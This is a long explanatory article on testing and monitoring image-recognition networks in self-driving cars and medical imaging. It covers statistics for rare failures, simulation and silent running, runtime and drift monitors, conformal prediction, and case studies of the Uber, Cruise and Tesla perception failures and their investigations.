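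The 200,000 is hard to justify. According to the same message, confidence after safe operation depends heavily on the confidence beforehand, and strong claims remain hard to prove. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out that starting from ignorance does not solve this, because different ways of expressing ignorance can lead to conflicting advice. The developer should state the assumed prior evidence so that others can recalculate the result without it.

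### Ways round the limit

Developers combine several methods to reduce the number of ordinary encounters they need:

| Method | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted collection | The miss rate in rare conditions that someone thought of | How common those conditions are, and what nobody thought of |
| Synthetic images | That one change, such as added rain, causes misses | The miss rate on real images |
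| Simulation | That a chain of events can end in a crash | Whether a car that never crashes in simulation is safe |
| Injected errors | Which perception errors the driving software tolerates | How often the network makes those errors |
| Silent running | How often the network disagrees with the existing process | Errors that both make, and how people react to the output |
| Staged release | The rate of harm in limited real use | Rates too low to measure with the cases so far |

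### Targeted collection

Suppose pedestrians in dark clothing at night make up 1% of encounters. A random sample of 300,000 encounters would contain about 3,000 of them, but a developer who looks for them specifically can collect 3,000 without recording the rest. If the detector misses none, its miss rate in this slice is at most one in 1,000, with 95% confidence. The slice then adds at most one in 100,000 to the overall miss rate, which could use up the whole limit on that rate. With 30,000 such cases and no misses, the slice adds at most one in a million, leaving nine-tenths of the limit for the other slices.

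Searching recordings for pedestrians with the detector under test can bias the test set, because any people the detector misses are left out. Lidar, a different network or human reviewers can find at least some of these people. Staged scenes avoid this problem, but actors may walk more predictably than real pedestrians.

### How faithful synthetic images are

Synthetic images let a tester repeat one scene in sunshine, rain and darkness with everything else unchanged. But a network may react to the way the images were made. The review *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) reports that detectors trained on synthetic images often do much worse on real ones, and traces the gap to differences in objects, backgrounds, sensors and scene layout, which can also distort a test.

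Even a synthetic image that looks right and produces the right output may not test the network the way a real one does. In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) used ten image generators to produce synthetic counterparts of 96 real street images. They ran three networks that predicted the steering angle, the drivable area and the lane lines on every pair. For each image, they searched for a small change in the pixels that would shift the output by a set amount. The pixels that changed most show which parts of the image the output depended on.

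In 426 of 2,880 comparisons (15%), the synthetic image ranked well for appearance and matching output, but the network relied on different parts of the scene as evidence. Safaei and colleagues ranked the images against one another and the count depends on their cut-offs, so the 15% is not the share of synthetic images that are unfit for testing. In a check on 60 further pairs, which is easier to interpret, the correlation between how well the outputs matched and how much the evidence differed was between −0.07 and −0.02 for the three networks. Matching outputs were therefore almost no indication of matching evidence. All the images come from five scenes in one collection, and a difference in evidence need not change a test result. Before relying on synthetic images for a slice, a developer should still check on matched pairs that the network misses the same objects in both versions.

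### Simulation

A simulator can run thousands of dangerous situations without hurting anyone, but it can miss failures that happen on the road and produce failures that would not happen there. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, reports engineers' view that a simulator may be good enough for testing planning but unsuitable for testing perception, because shadows, reflections and sensor behaviour are hard to reproduce.

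In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026) measured how often simulation gave false alarms and how often it missed real failures. They used a small rover that steers by running a neural network on camera images, and searched for patches of noise that would make it leave its track when added to those images. For each of 60 patches, they compared two simulated runs with the result on the real rover. When the simulated rover left the track, the real one did too in 58 of 61 cases (95%). But of the 86 simulated runs with patches that made the real rover fail, 28 ended safely, giving a detection rate of only 67%.

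The 95% precision depends on how common failures were. In this sample, 43 of the 60 patches made the real rover fail. If only 5% had, the same error rates would give a precision of about 29%. The 67% is also less certain than it looks, because Sohail and colleagues counted the two simulated runs of each patch as independent. With 86 independent cases, the 95% confidence interval would be about 57% to 77%. If both runs of a patch always had the same result, there would be only 43 independent cases, and the interval would be 53% to 81%. The real track also had tighter turns than the simulated one, which may explain some of the missed failures.

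*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) shows that perception can cause differences between simulated and real test results. The researchers drove a small-scale car and its digital copy round indoor tracks. One driving system, which located obstacles with a laser-based depth sensor, failed in 4 of 8 real runs on a course with obstacles at a bend, but in none of 8 simulated runs. When they gave it the true positions of the obstacles, it completed every run in both settings, so the simulation had not reproduced a perception problem that occurred on the real track.

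A second system used a neural network to steer directly from camera images. In an unfamiliar room, it failed all three real runs and none of the three simulated ones. On the course with obstacles at a bend, it failed none of the five real runs and all five simulated ones. Adding simulated obstacles to live sensor data from the real car produced the same number of failures as the real runs in all three cases. There were few runs, but this mixed method looks promising for perception tests because it keeps the real camera and lighting.

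A few real tests can also confirm that a simulated effect exists. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) covers 9,726 simulated scenarios in its main experiments and a limited number of tests with a real vehicle. Perception also got worse in the real tests, as expected, which supports the direction of the effect but gives little evidence of its size.

Most research on the gap between simulated and real driving does not examine test results. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies and found that only 61 reported more than one of four kinds of measurement: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. They warn that building a simulator from real recordings does not by itself show that tests in it pass and fail as they would on the road.

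### Injected perception errors

In error injection, the tester removes, adds, moves or delays objects in the list that perception passes to the driving software, so the test does not need realistic images.

*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) reports 18,356 simulations of a car crossing a junction without traffic lights, where five other vehicles had right of way. Errors were injected into the car's perception in 9,661 of them. The odds of a collision were about 1 in 100 without injected errors and 3.09 times as high with them. Removing a real vehicle from what the car perceived multiplied the odds by 5.20, and adding a phantom one multiplied them by 2.23. A delay of 0.29 seconds made no significant difference, but 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. A developer could use the delay results to set a limit for this junction.

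Persistent errors were worse than intermittent ones, as in the simulations by Piazzoni and colleagues. Errors that lasted for a whole run raised the odds by a factor of 3.86, compared with 2.34 for intermittent errors, although both kinds used the same range of probabilities.

With an error probability of 1% or 5%, the odds did not change significantly, while at 50% they rose 8.53 times. The results at 1% and 5% are weak evidence that rare errors are harmless, because in half of the design the software decided only once per run whether to inject an error. At the 1% setting, about 99 in 100 of those runs therefore contained no injected error.

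The injected errors also appeared to reduce the average closest distance to another vehicle from 8.62 to 7.02 metres, but this result is doubtful because the reduction was almost as large at the 1% setting (1.62 metres) as at 50% (1.77 metres). This suggests that the baseline runs differed from the others in some other way. The results also depend on the timing of traffic at one junction and on very simple driving software. When the injected error concerned the third vehicle, the odds of a collision fell to about a quarter of the baseline.

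### Silent running

In silent running, also known as shadow mode, the network processes live data while the driver, cashier or doctor works as before and nobody acts on its output. The developer then compares the output with what the person did. If the driver brakes for a pedestrian and the network detects no one, it may have missed the pedestrian. This tests the network on the real mix of conditions, with the cameras and computers it will use in deployment.

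With silent running, a million customers' cars that each cover 10,000 miles a year can supply 275 million miles in about ten days. The bottleneck is then finding out what was really in front of the cars. Reviewers who check only the cases where the driver and the network disagreed never see the pedestrians that both missed, so they also need to check a random sample of the other cases.

A shop may need a large random sample of baskets to measure how often its network misses unscanned items. If 1% of checkouts include an unscanned item, 500 random baskets will contain about five, far too few for a reliable estimate. To find 100, staff have to check about 10,000 baskets. In a hospital, running the network silently has the advantage that doctors draw their outlines without seeing the network's. Such independent outlines are harder to get once doctors start correcting the network's outlines instead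 of drawing their own.

### Staged release

In a staged release, the developer first deploys the system at a few sites or in easy conditions, usually with a person ready to step in, and expands its use as evidence accumulates. Unlike the other methods, a staged release exposes the public to the failures it is meant to measure.

The rule of three can help set the size of each stage. After n encounters without a failure, the failure rate is at most about 3/n, so the next m encounters will produce at most about 3m/n failures on average. That limit is three failures for a stage as large as all the earlier testing combined, and 0.3 for a stage a tenth as large. Growing from 3,000 encounters to 300,000 takes seven stages if each one doubles the total, but 49 if each increases it by a tenth.

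The calculation holds only if the next stage resembles the earlier ones. A new city, shop layout or scanner needs its own count, and so does a new software version unless the developer can show that the change does not affect the result. Whenever the human supervisor steps in, someone must also judge whether the system would otherwise have failed. In hospitals, a stage can be a randomized trial that compares patient outcomes with and without the system. Kalra and Paddock expect some uncertainty about safety to remain after any amount of testing, so they recommend pilot studies before self-driving cars are widely used, with developers, insurers, government and consumers sharing the liability.

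## Detecting failures while the system is in use

Tests before release can't cover every situation, so developers also look for failures during use. A runtime monitor checks each output as it appears, to catch errors before they do harm. Drift monitoring compares results over weeks or months to detect whether the system has got worse. In a hospital, a runtime monitor might catch the one scan in a hundred on which a network outlines the wrong tissue. Drift monitoring might show that these errors have risen to three in a hundred scans since the hospital bought a new scanner.

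### Confidence and disagreement

The simplest runtime monitor flags outputs with low confidence. Its threshold means little unless the developer first calibrates the confidence, usually with temperature scaling, which divides every score by a constant T before the softmax. If the network gives class k the score z_k, its scaled probability is

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over all classes. The developer tries different values of T on labelled images kept out of training and keeps the one that makes the correct labels most probable overall. Suppose a two-class network scores "tumour" 3 points above "no tumour" on many scans. Softmax turns that gap into 95%, but only 82% of those answers are right. With T = 2, the same gap gives 82%. Scaling a two-class network doesn't change which scans it is least confident about, so it makes the threshold meaningful without helping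 the monitor find more errors.

Confidence is also a poor guide to whether a detector has missed an object entirely. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tried to identify the nuScenes frames in which the lidar detector CenterPoint had missed a road user ahead. Using a low maximum confidence in the frame as the warning sign gave an AUROC of 0.436, worse than guessing. This is probably because frames with a missed object tend to contain more objects, which makes them more likely to include a very confident detection.

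A monitor can also measure the combined uncertainty of an ensemble, which is several separately built networks that process the same image. For each voxel, it averages the networks' probabilities to get p and computes the entropy, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 0 when the average is certain and 1 when it is 50%. The entropy is 0.29 if three networks all give 0.95, but 0.97 if they give 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, which average 0.6. The monitor scores each scan by its average entropy over the outlined region, and scans that score above a threshold go to a person.

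In *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation*, Oliveira-Stahl, Schroder and colleagues (2026) tested whether entropy, a measure of uncertainty, could detect poor outlines of the hippocampus, a brain structure that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease. They outlined it on MRI scans by combining two convolutional networks with a program that matches each scan to hand-labelled examples. Entropy flagged 91.7% of the outlines with a Dice score below 0.82, but only 44.2% of the outlines it flagged scored that low. In 100 scans, it would flag up to 35, of which about 15 would be real failures. Both rates are uncertain because the scans came from only 59 patients. The researchers also chose a separate threshold for each of their three datasets, so a new hospital would need its own labelled scans to set one.

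A hospital can use an ensemble to check a commercial product whose inner workings it can't see. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, trained five networks of different designs to check a commercial detector of bleeding in the brain. On 2,919 CT scans, the detector made 592 errors. At least one of the five networks disagreed with it on 454 of these, but on the other 138 (23%) all five made the same mistake. Most of the 138 scans showed extremely faint bleeding or something that closely resembled bleeding. At least one network also disagreed with 848 of the detector's 2,327 correct results, so if every scan with a disagreement went to a radiologist, the radiologist would have to review 45% of all scans.

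### Unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector flags images that differ from the training images. The developer runs the training images through a network and records the values that one of its layers produces, called features. For a new image, the detector measures how far its features lie from the recorded ones. A common measure is the squared Mahalanobis distance, (e − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e − μ), where e lists the new image's features, μ lists their training averages and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary together. If the features are uncorrelated, the detector can divide each feature's difference from its average by its standard deviation, square the results and add them. With two such features, an image that is one standard deviation from the average on one and three on the other scores 1 + 9 = 10.

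Object detectors also fail on familiar kinds of images. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) tried to predict in which COCO photographs YOLOv8 would miss a person. Three out-of-distribution detectors had AUROCs between 0.525 and 0.543, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. These detectors are designed to flag unusual images, but a half-hidden person is easy to miss even in a photograph of an ordinary street.

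Their own monitor reached 0.929. They trained it on images labelled by whether YOLOv8 had missed anyone, and it compares the detector's features with those of DINO, a general-purpose image network. At a threshold set for 5% false warnings, YOLOv8 found 84.5% of the people in the images that the monitor accepted, compared with 64.3% in all images. In images with rain, snow or fog, the improvement was much smaller, from 66.1% to 71.4%. The monitor has to run DINO on every image, and Zimmermann and colleagues leave open whether that is fast enough for live use.

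Segmentation checks have the same weakness if they use only the image. Joham, Guglielmo and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection*, ran an nnU-Net on prostate MRI scans from five outside sites, where its average Dice score ranged from 0.18 to 0.89. They ranked the scans by how likely the outline was to be bad, using an error scale where 0 is a perfect ranking. Within sites, the distance between whole-image features and those of the training scans scored 7.3, while a distance based only on the shape of the outline scored 2.8. The shape-based distance requires only summary statistics from correct outlines, so it can be computed without the network or the original training scans.

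Whole-image distance looked somewhat better, at 6.6, when Joham and colleagues ranked the scans from all five sites together. It could distinguish the difficult sites from the easy ones, which helps a company decide where to send its reviewers. A single hospital needs to know which of its own outlines are wrong, so it should ask for results measured within one site.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to turn a network's scores into a rule with a guaranteed average error rate. For a classifier, the rule returns a set of labels instead of one. Suppose a hospital wants the set to contain the correct label for 90% of scans, and has 99 labelled scans that the network did not train on. For each of these scans, the hospital records the probability the network assigned to the correct label. It then uses the tenth lowest of these probabilities, say 15%, as a threshold.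 For a new scan, the system returns every label with a probability of at least 15%. If the network assigns 60% to cyst, 30% to tumour and 10% to normal tissue, the set contains cyst and tumour, and a doctor decides between them.

If the new scan comes from the same population as the 99, the probability the network gives its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when sorted with theirs. Only ten of those places are below the tenth-lowest of the original 99 values, so the set leaves out the correct label at most 10% of the time. This guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that swapping the new case with any of the labelled ones would not change the odds. A new scanner or a different kind of patient can break this assumption by changing how often the network gives the correct label a low probability. Calibrating on frames from a handful of drives also breaks it,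 because a frame from a new drive is not interchangeable with them.

For segmentation, a related method called conformal risk control sets the voxel threshold so that the network misses at most a share α of the organ on average. The threshold must satisfy (nR + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α, where R is the average share missed on n labelled scans. For a limit of 10%, R can be at most 5.3% with 19 scans and 9.1% with 99. With eight scans no threshold qualifies, because even R = 0 gives 1/9, or 11%.

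Adhikary, Chabi and Mastmeyer (2026), in *Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation*, measured what happens when the assumption fails. They used a stricter variant of this rule to set thresholds for 12 organs on one collection of CT scans, then applied them to 163 scans from a second collection, many from patients with organs removed. The average missed share exceeded the 10% limit for seven organs, and for the duodenum it rose from 6% to 30%. Both adrenal glands stayed within the limit only because their threshold was zero, which labels every voxel in the scan as adrenal gland.

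Resetting the thresholds on 25 scans from the second collection restored useful control for six organs. Conformal risk control needed 10 to 15 scans for the same six, but it limits the average error, and the error for an individual patient can be much higher. With 25 scans, up to 17% of cases for a given organ still exceeded the limit, and in the worst of these the network missed nearly the whole organ.

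An average can also hide a high rate of one kind of error. *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (Paul, Shovo and Lee, 2026) presents a monitor that marks the parts of an outline a reviewer should check. It was meant to leave at most 20% of the wrong pixels unmarked. On photographs of skin lesions, a single threshold left 18% of the wrong pixels unmarked overall, but 32% of those away from the outline's edge. These include whole parts of a lesion that the network missed, which a reviewer who follows the edge won't notice.

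A separate threshold for those areas cut the 32% to 19%, while the marked area grew only from 9.8% to 11.4% of the image. On breast ultrasound the marked area grew more, and a reviewer would have to check more than a third of the picture in one image in ten. On an outside set of skin photographs, the same thresholds left 26% of the errors away from the edge unmarked until Paul and colleagues recalibrated them on 100 images from that set.

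### Comparing sensors

Two sensors are useful to a monitor when they fail for different reasons. Darkness can hide a pedestrian from a camera but not from lidar, which supplies its own light. The monitor converts the objects detected by each sensor to the same coordinates, drops those too far from the car's path to matter, and pairs up the rest. It raises a warning if only one sensor detects an object or if the two classify it differently.

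*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor that compares camera and lidar detections in a car by putting a box with a picture of a car on it in the road. The camera network labelled the box a truck, the lidar network found no vehicle, and the monitor triggered an emergency stop. A disagreement between two sensors shows that one of them is wrong but not which, so a system that has to keep driving needs a third sensor to determine which is right. The tests used staged scenes in a car park and did not produce detection or false-warning rates. Comparing sensors also cannot reveal a pedestrian whom neither can detect, such as one behind a parked van.

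### Acting on a warning

What a system can do with a warning depends on how often the warnings are wrong. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes a monitor by its safety gain (the dangerous outputs it stops), its residual hazard (those it lets through) and its availability cost (the safe outputs it rejects). Yatbaz and colleagues measured this trade-off for a monitor that reads CenterPoint's internal values over four frames. The detector had missed at least one road user in 15% of the test frames, which also determines the share of warnings that are right:

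| Frames with a miss that the monitor catches | Good frames it wrongly flags | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 27% |
| 80% | 50% | 22% |
| 90% | 64% | 20% |
| 95% | 76% | 18% |

A car that stopped at every one of these warnings would hardly move, but it can slow down instead. With the 0.4-second delay and 6 m/s² braking used earlier, cutting the speed from 30 to 15 mph shortens the stopping distance from about 20 metres to 6. A car can also switch to a simpler detector, call a remote operator, or alert the driver, as Tesla's cars do when a camera's view is poor.

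All of these responses come too late if the pedestrian is already within the car's stopping distance. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore also tried to predict misses before they happened. The AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.692 for the current frame to 0.668 for 2.5 seconds ahead. Part of this performance may come from misses that had already begun and continued, for which the warning would not have been early.

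Hospitals usually have more time, so the software can abstain and leave the outline to a person, but this takes longer. At the Mayo Clinic, specialists correct a network's outlines of arteries in the head and neck. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median turnaround there was 19 minutes when the network produced an outline and 44 minutes when it failed to.

People may also stop paying attention if most warnings are false. Zimmermann and colleagues call alarm fatigue a key challenge for monitors, but they didn't test it on people. The detection rates above show how many errors would be corrected only if someone acts on every warning. If a monitor catches 90% of bad outlines and reviewers dismiss a third of the correct warnings, only 60% of the bad outlines get corrected. A hospital can measure this by slipping scans with known errors into the reviewers' queue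 and counting how many they correct.

### Noticing a decline

Regulators increasingly expect makers of medical software to watch for drift, but *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes current monitoring in radiology as often manual and reactive, relying on complaints and occasional audits. A more systematic approach tracks the model's inputs, its outputs, or its accuracy on a labelled sample.

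Tracking inputs needs no labels and can raise an alert the same day. Cook and colleagues monitor 17 imaging programs that together run more than 10,000 times a week. They get an alert when a new scanner model appears or a scan setting leaves its earlier range. They also use statistical tests to compare the distributions of settings, such as Kolmogorov–Smirnov, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative curves. Counting runs is also useful. The weekly count fell to zero for two programs, in one case because a changed label on the scans stopped the software from sending them to the network.

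An input can change without making the system less accurate. A new scanner might make every image twice as bright, but if the preprocessing divides each image by its average brightness, the network receives the same numbers as before. At Clalit, an Israeli health provider, software predicts hospital admissions from 48 items in patients' records. In 2023 its monitoring detected a shift in the results of one blood test, and the team reran the model with and without a correction to judge the effect. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) points out that the same shift in a more influential item could have affected the predictions.

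Accuracy can also fall because the correct answer changes while the inputs stay the same. Suppose a network outlines 80 cm³ of tissue exactly as a hospital's doctors used to, but a new treatment guideline adds a margin that enlarges the region to 100 cm³. The scans and the network's outlines look the same as before, so tracking inputs and outputs cannot detect that the Dice score has dropped from 1 to 2 × 80 / (80 + 100) = 0.89.

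Output tracking measures quantities such as the share of scans a network flags. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), Google's mammography software ran silently at 12 London screening sites, with a threshold chosen on images from 2016. On older images from five screening services, it would have called back 6.5% of women for further tests. At that rate, chance would rarely push the share above 8.8% in a group of 1,000 women (three standard deviations). At the two London services, the rates were 11.3% and 12.3%. The researchers noticed within about two weeks and adjusted the threshold, which lowered the rates to 6.7% and 10%. The AUROC had stayed at 0.98, so a team tracking only AUROC would have missed the problem.

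A software update on a scanner can abruptly change a model's balance between missed disease and false alarms. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* describes a simulation in which an update that sharpened the images had this effect. Realigning the model's new scores with the old ones restored the balance without labels. This kind of correction is safe only if the mix of patients has stayed the same. If disease has become more common, realignment can hide the increase by pushing the scores back down.

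Stable outputs don't prove stable accuracy, because new misses and new false alarms can cancel out. Measuring accuracy requires labelling a random sample that includes cases where the system found nothing, since that is where the misses are. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays that the software classified as normal. It also warns that hospitals can't rely on incident reports, because users submit too few of them.

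Collecting enough labelled cases is slow when the target is rare. The London trial included 9,266 women, of whom 73 had a cancer detected at screening. At that rate, a service would need to screen about 12,700 women to find 100 cancers, and even then it could not reliably distinguish a miss rate of 5% from one of 8%. It therefore makes sense to track the system's inputs and outputs every week and label more cases when there is an unexplained change.

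The more often a system is checked, the more likely it is that at least one check will give a false warning. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) treats each check as a hypothesis test. If weekly tests are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false warning, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95^52, or 93%. Lowering the chance to 0.1% per test reduces the yearly chance to 5%, but the monitor then needs a larger change, or more weeks of data, before it gives a warning.

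### Testing an update

When developers retrain a network to fix a problem, the new version may fail on cases that the old one handled correctly. A comparison of average scores can hide this, so the developer should run both versions on the same cases and compare them one by one. In this invented example, each version processes 10,000 pedestrian encounters:

| | New version finds | New version misses |
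|---|---|---|
| **Old version finds** | 9,850 | 50 |
| **Old version misses** | 70 | 30 |

The number of misses falls from 100 to 80, but 50 of the 80 are new. The developer should look at those 50 for a common cause. If 30 of them are wheelchair users, the update has made the car more dangerous for one group and should not go out, even though total misses fell. The improvement is also uncertain. If the two versions were equally good, the 120 encounters on which they differ would split at least as unevenly as 70 to 50 about 8% of the time.

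Besides fresh cases, the test set should include every failure seen in use, to confirm that old faults have not returned. The pass mark for each slice of the data should also limit the number of new errors, with the strictest limits where errors do the most harm.

Updating the network can also invalidate its monitor. Adhikary and colleagues point out that a conformal threshold set for one network carries no formal guarantee for another. Paul and colleagues moved their error monitor to a different segmentation network and reset only its thresholds. The monitor still met its target on skin photographs, but to do so it had to mark 12.6% of the image, compared with 10.3% for a monitor trained on the new network's own errors. The developer therefore has to recalibrate the confidence scores and retest the monitor together with each new version of the network.

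The hospital needs to repeat the comparison when someone else updates the equipment. *The impact of updated imaging software* tested breast cancer models on ultrasound images made before and after a software update, and found that some generalised well and others poorly. After passing these tests, a new version can run silently beside the old one and then be introduced at a few sites before the rest, with the old version kept ready to replace it if new errors appear.

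## Perception failures in self-driving and driver-assistance systems

The software in a self-driving car works in stages. Perception turns sensor data into a list of objects, prediction estimates where each one will move, and planning decides how the car responds. When a car hits someone or breaks a traffic law, the fault may lie in any of these stages, or with a person who was supposed to step in. Official documents sometimes give enough detail to tell which.

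In the United States, most of these documents come from the road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). It opens a preliminary evaluation when complaints or crashes point to a possible defect. It may upgrade this to an engineering analysis, the last step before it closes the case or presses for a recall. A company that recalls its vehicles files a report giving its own account of the defect and the remedy. NHTSA can open a recall query if the remedy may not have worked.

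### Uber in 2018 and Cruise in 2023

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published a second-by-second reconstruction in 2019. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, and its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph and was about 110 metres away. Assuming the same 0.4-second delay and 6 m/s² braking as earlier, it needed about 40 metres to stop.

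The software first classified Herzberg as a vehicle and then switched several times between "vehicle" and "other". In the last three seconds it changed to "bicycle", then "unknown", then "bicycle" again. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it repeatedly treated her as stationary. It also did not account for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

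The software identified a coming collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had added a one-second delay before emergency action to avoid braking for false alarms, and that delay used up nearly all the remaining time. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking, and the safety driver was looking at a phone.

The changing labels were a perception failure, but the sensors had detected the woman in time. If the software had kept her earlier positions each time her label changed, they would have shown an object moving steadily towards the car's lane.

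The second case took place in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked hard but still hit her before stopping. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

Engineers at the consultancy Exponent, working for Cruise's lawyers, found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, for which its programmed response was to leave the traffic lane. The software was not tracking the woman, although one of the side cameras showed her legs. Pulling over makes sense after a minor bump, so the planning software worked as its designers intended, but with false information about where the woman was. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed the software to keep them stationary after such a collision.

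### Two Tesla investigations

Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Despite the name, the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. NHTSA has investigated Tesla's systems for both kinds of error, braking for nothing and failing to respond to something:

| | Unexpected braking | Reduced visibility |
|---|---|---|
| Typical conditions | Sunshine, with shadows on the road | Glare, fog or dust |
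| Cars covered | 695,000 | 3,203,754 |
| Reports | About 25,900 cars | 9 crashes |
| Known harm | No collisions identified | One death, one injury |
| Status | Closed in June 2026 | Engineering analysis since March 2026 |

NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) summarizes the first investigation, which covered Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022 whose drivers were using FSD, Autopilot (Tesla's simpler assistance system) or adaptive cruise control. The car typically lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead in its lane. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes.

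The most likely cause of the braking is a false detection, since the edge of a dark shadow can trigger an edge filter as strongly as the edge of an object. But NHTSA does not identify what the software detected. A later stage could also have caused some of the braking, for example by predicting that a car in the next lane was about to cut in.

Reports covered about one car in 27, yet NHTSA saw only a low demonstrated hazard. Following distance helps explain why. At 65 mph, a car following two seconds behind has a gap of about 58 metres. If the car in front loses 20 mph over three seconds, the gap shrinks by about 13 metres, even if the driver behind does nothing. A driver following half a second behind has a gap of only 15 metres and would be in danger.

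Tesla released two updates in February and March 2022 to reduce the braking, and the number of reported incidents later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. These numbers are a rough measure of how often the braking occurred, because complaints to NHTSA also rose and fell with publicity. NHTSA closed the case without requiring any action from Tesla, but noted that closing it was not a finding that no defect exists.

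The second investigation concerns perception failures that happened together with failures of the runtime monitor, which Tesla calls a degradation detection system. The monitor is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is impaired and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes it reviewed, the monitor did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

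A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 114 metres to stop from 65 mph, a distance the car covers in 3.9 seconds at that speed. If a warning comes less than 3.9 seconds before impact, the driver cannot avoid hitting a stationary vehicle by braking alone. The monitor depended on the same cameras as the detector, so the conditions that hid a vehicle could also affect the warning.

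The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA seven months later and began developing an update to the monitor the next day. Tesla estimated that the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it.

When NHTSA opened the engineering analysis, it expressed concern about the monitor "both as originally deployed and later updated". It still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. It also added six recent incidents that may be related. Apparently, by early December 2026, Tesla had not issued a recall and NHTSA had not closed the analysis.

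The two investigations also show that the number of complaints is a poor measure of danger. Drivers notice at once when a car brakes for nothing, but when it fails to detect a vehicle ahead, an attentive driver may brake without knowing that the software missed it. These misses therefore come to light mainly through crashes. A developer who reduced complaints by raising the confidence threshold could make these misses more common.

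### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

Both investigations raise the question of whether cameras are enough. Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021 and rely on cameras alone. NHTSA said some of the data on unexpected braking fitted the timing of this change, but Tesla was also changing its software, so the timing does not establish that removing radar caused the problem.

Strong glare can push every pixel in part of a camera image to its maximum value. The 3×3 edge filter described earlier then gives 0 there, even if the outline of a lorry crosses the patch, and later layers cannot recover the outline from that frame. Fog and dust reduce the contrast between an object and its background. Radar's radio waves pass through fog and dust much better than light does, and radar measures distance and speed directly. But it gives a coarse picture, and reflections from bridges or metal signs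 can look like obstacles.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argues that people drive using their eyes, so cameras and good software should be enough. He also argues that extra sensors can make a car less safe, because the software has to choose between them when they disagree. This second argument has some merit, because the software can't determine from the disagreement alone which sensor is wrong.

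The benefit of a second sensor depends on how the software combines the two sensors' detections. Suppose that in fog a camera misses one stopped car in 100 and radar misses one in 50, and that their errors are independent. If the car brakes when either sensor detects something, it misses only one stopped car in 5,000, but it also brakes for both sensors' false alarms. If it brakes only when both sensors agree, it avoids most false alarms but misses about 3% of stopped cars, more than with either sensor alone.

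Tesla tries to address glare with a technique it calls direct photon counting. On an earnings call in April 2025, it described this as a breakthrough that eliminates the loss of vision. The name suggests that the network uses raw values from the camera chip, before the usual processing turns them into a picture. This could preserve detail that the processing would lose, but it would not recover detail where the chip is saturated, or remove fog or dust. NHTSA's documents contain no test results for the technique.

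Some evidence from inside Tesla, however, supports using radar with cameras. A Chinese news report, 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), relays an account by the website Electrek that engineers had warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras. Musk reportedly overruled them, but later acknowledged in a private message that high-resolution radar with cameras would be better than cameras alone. He maintained that no satisfactory radar was available at the time. In July 2026 NHTSA demanded records related to an internal Tesla document on radar.

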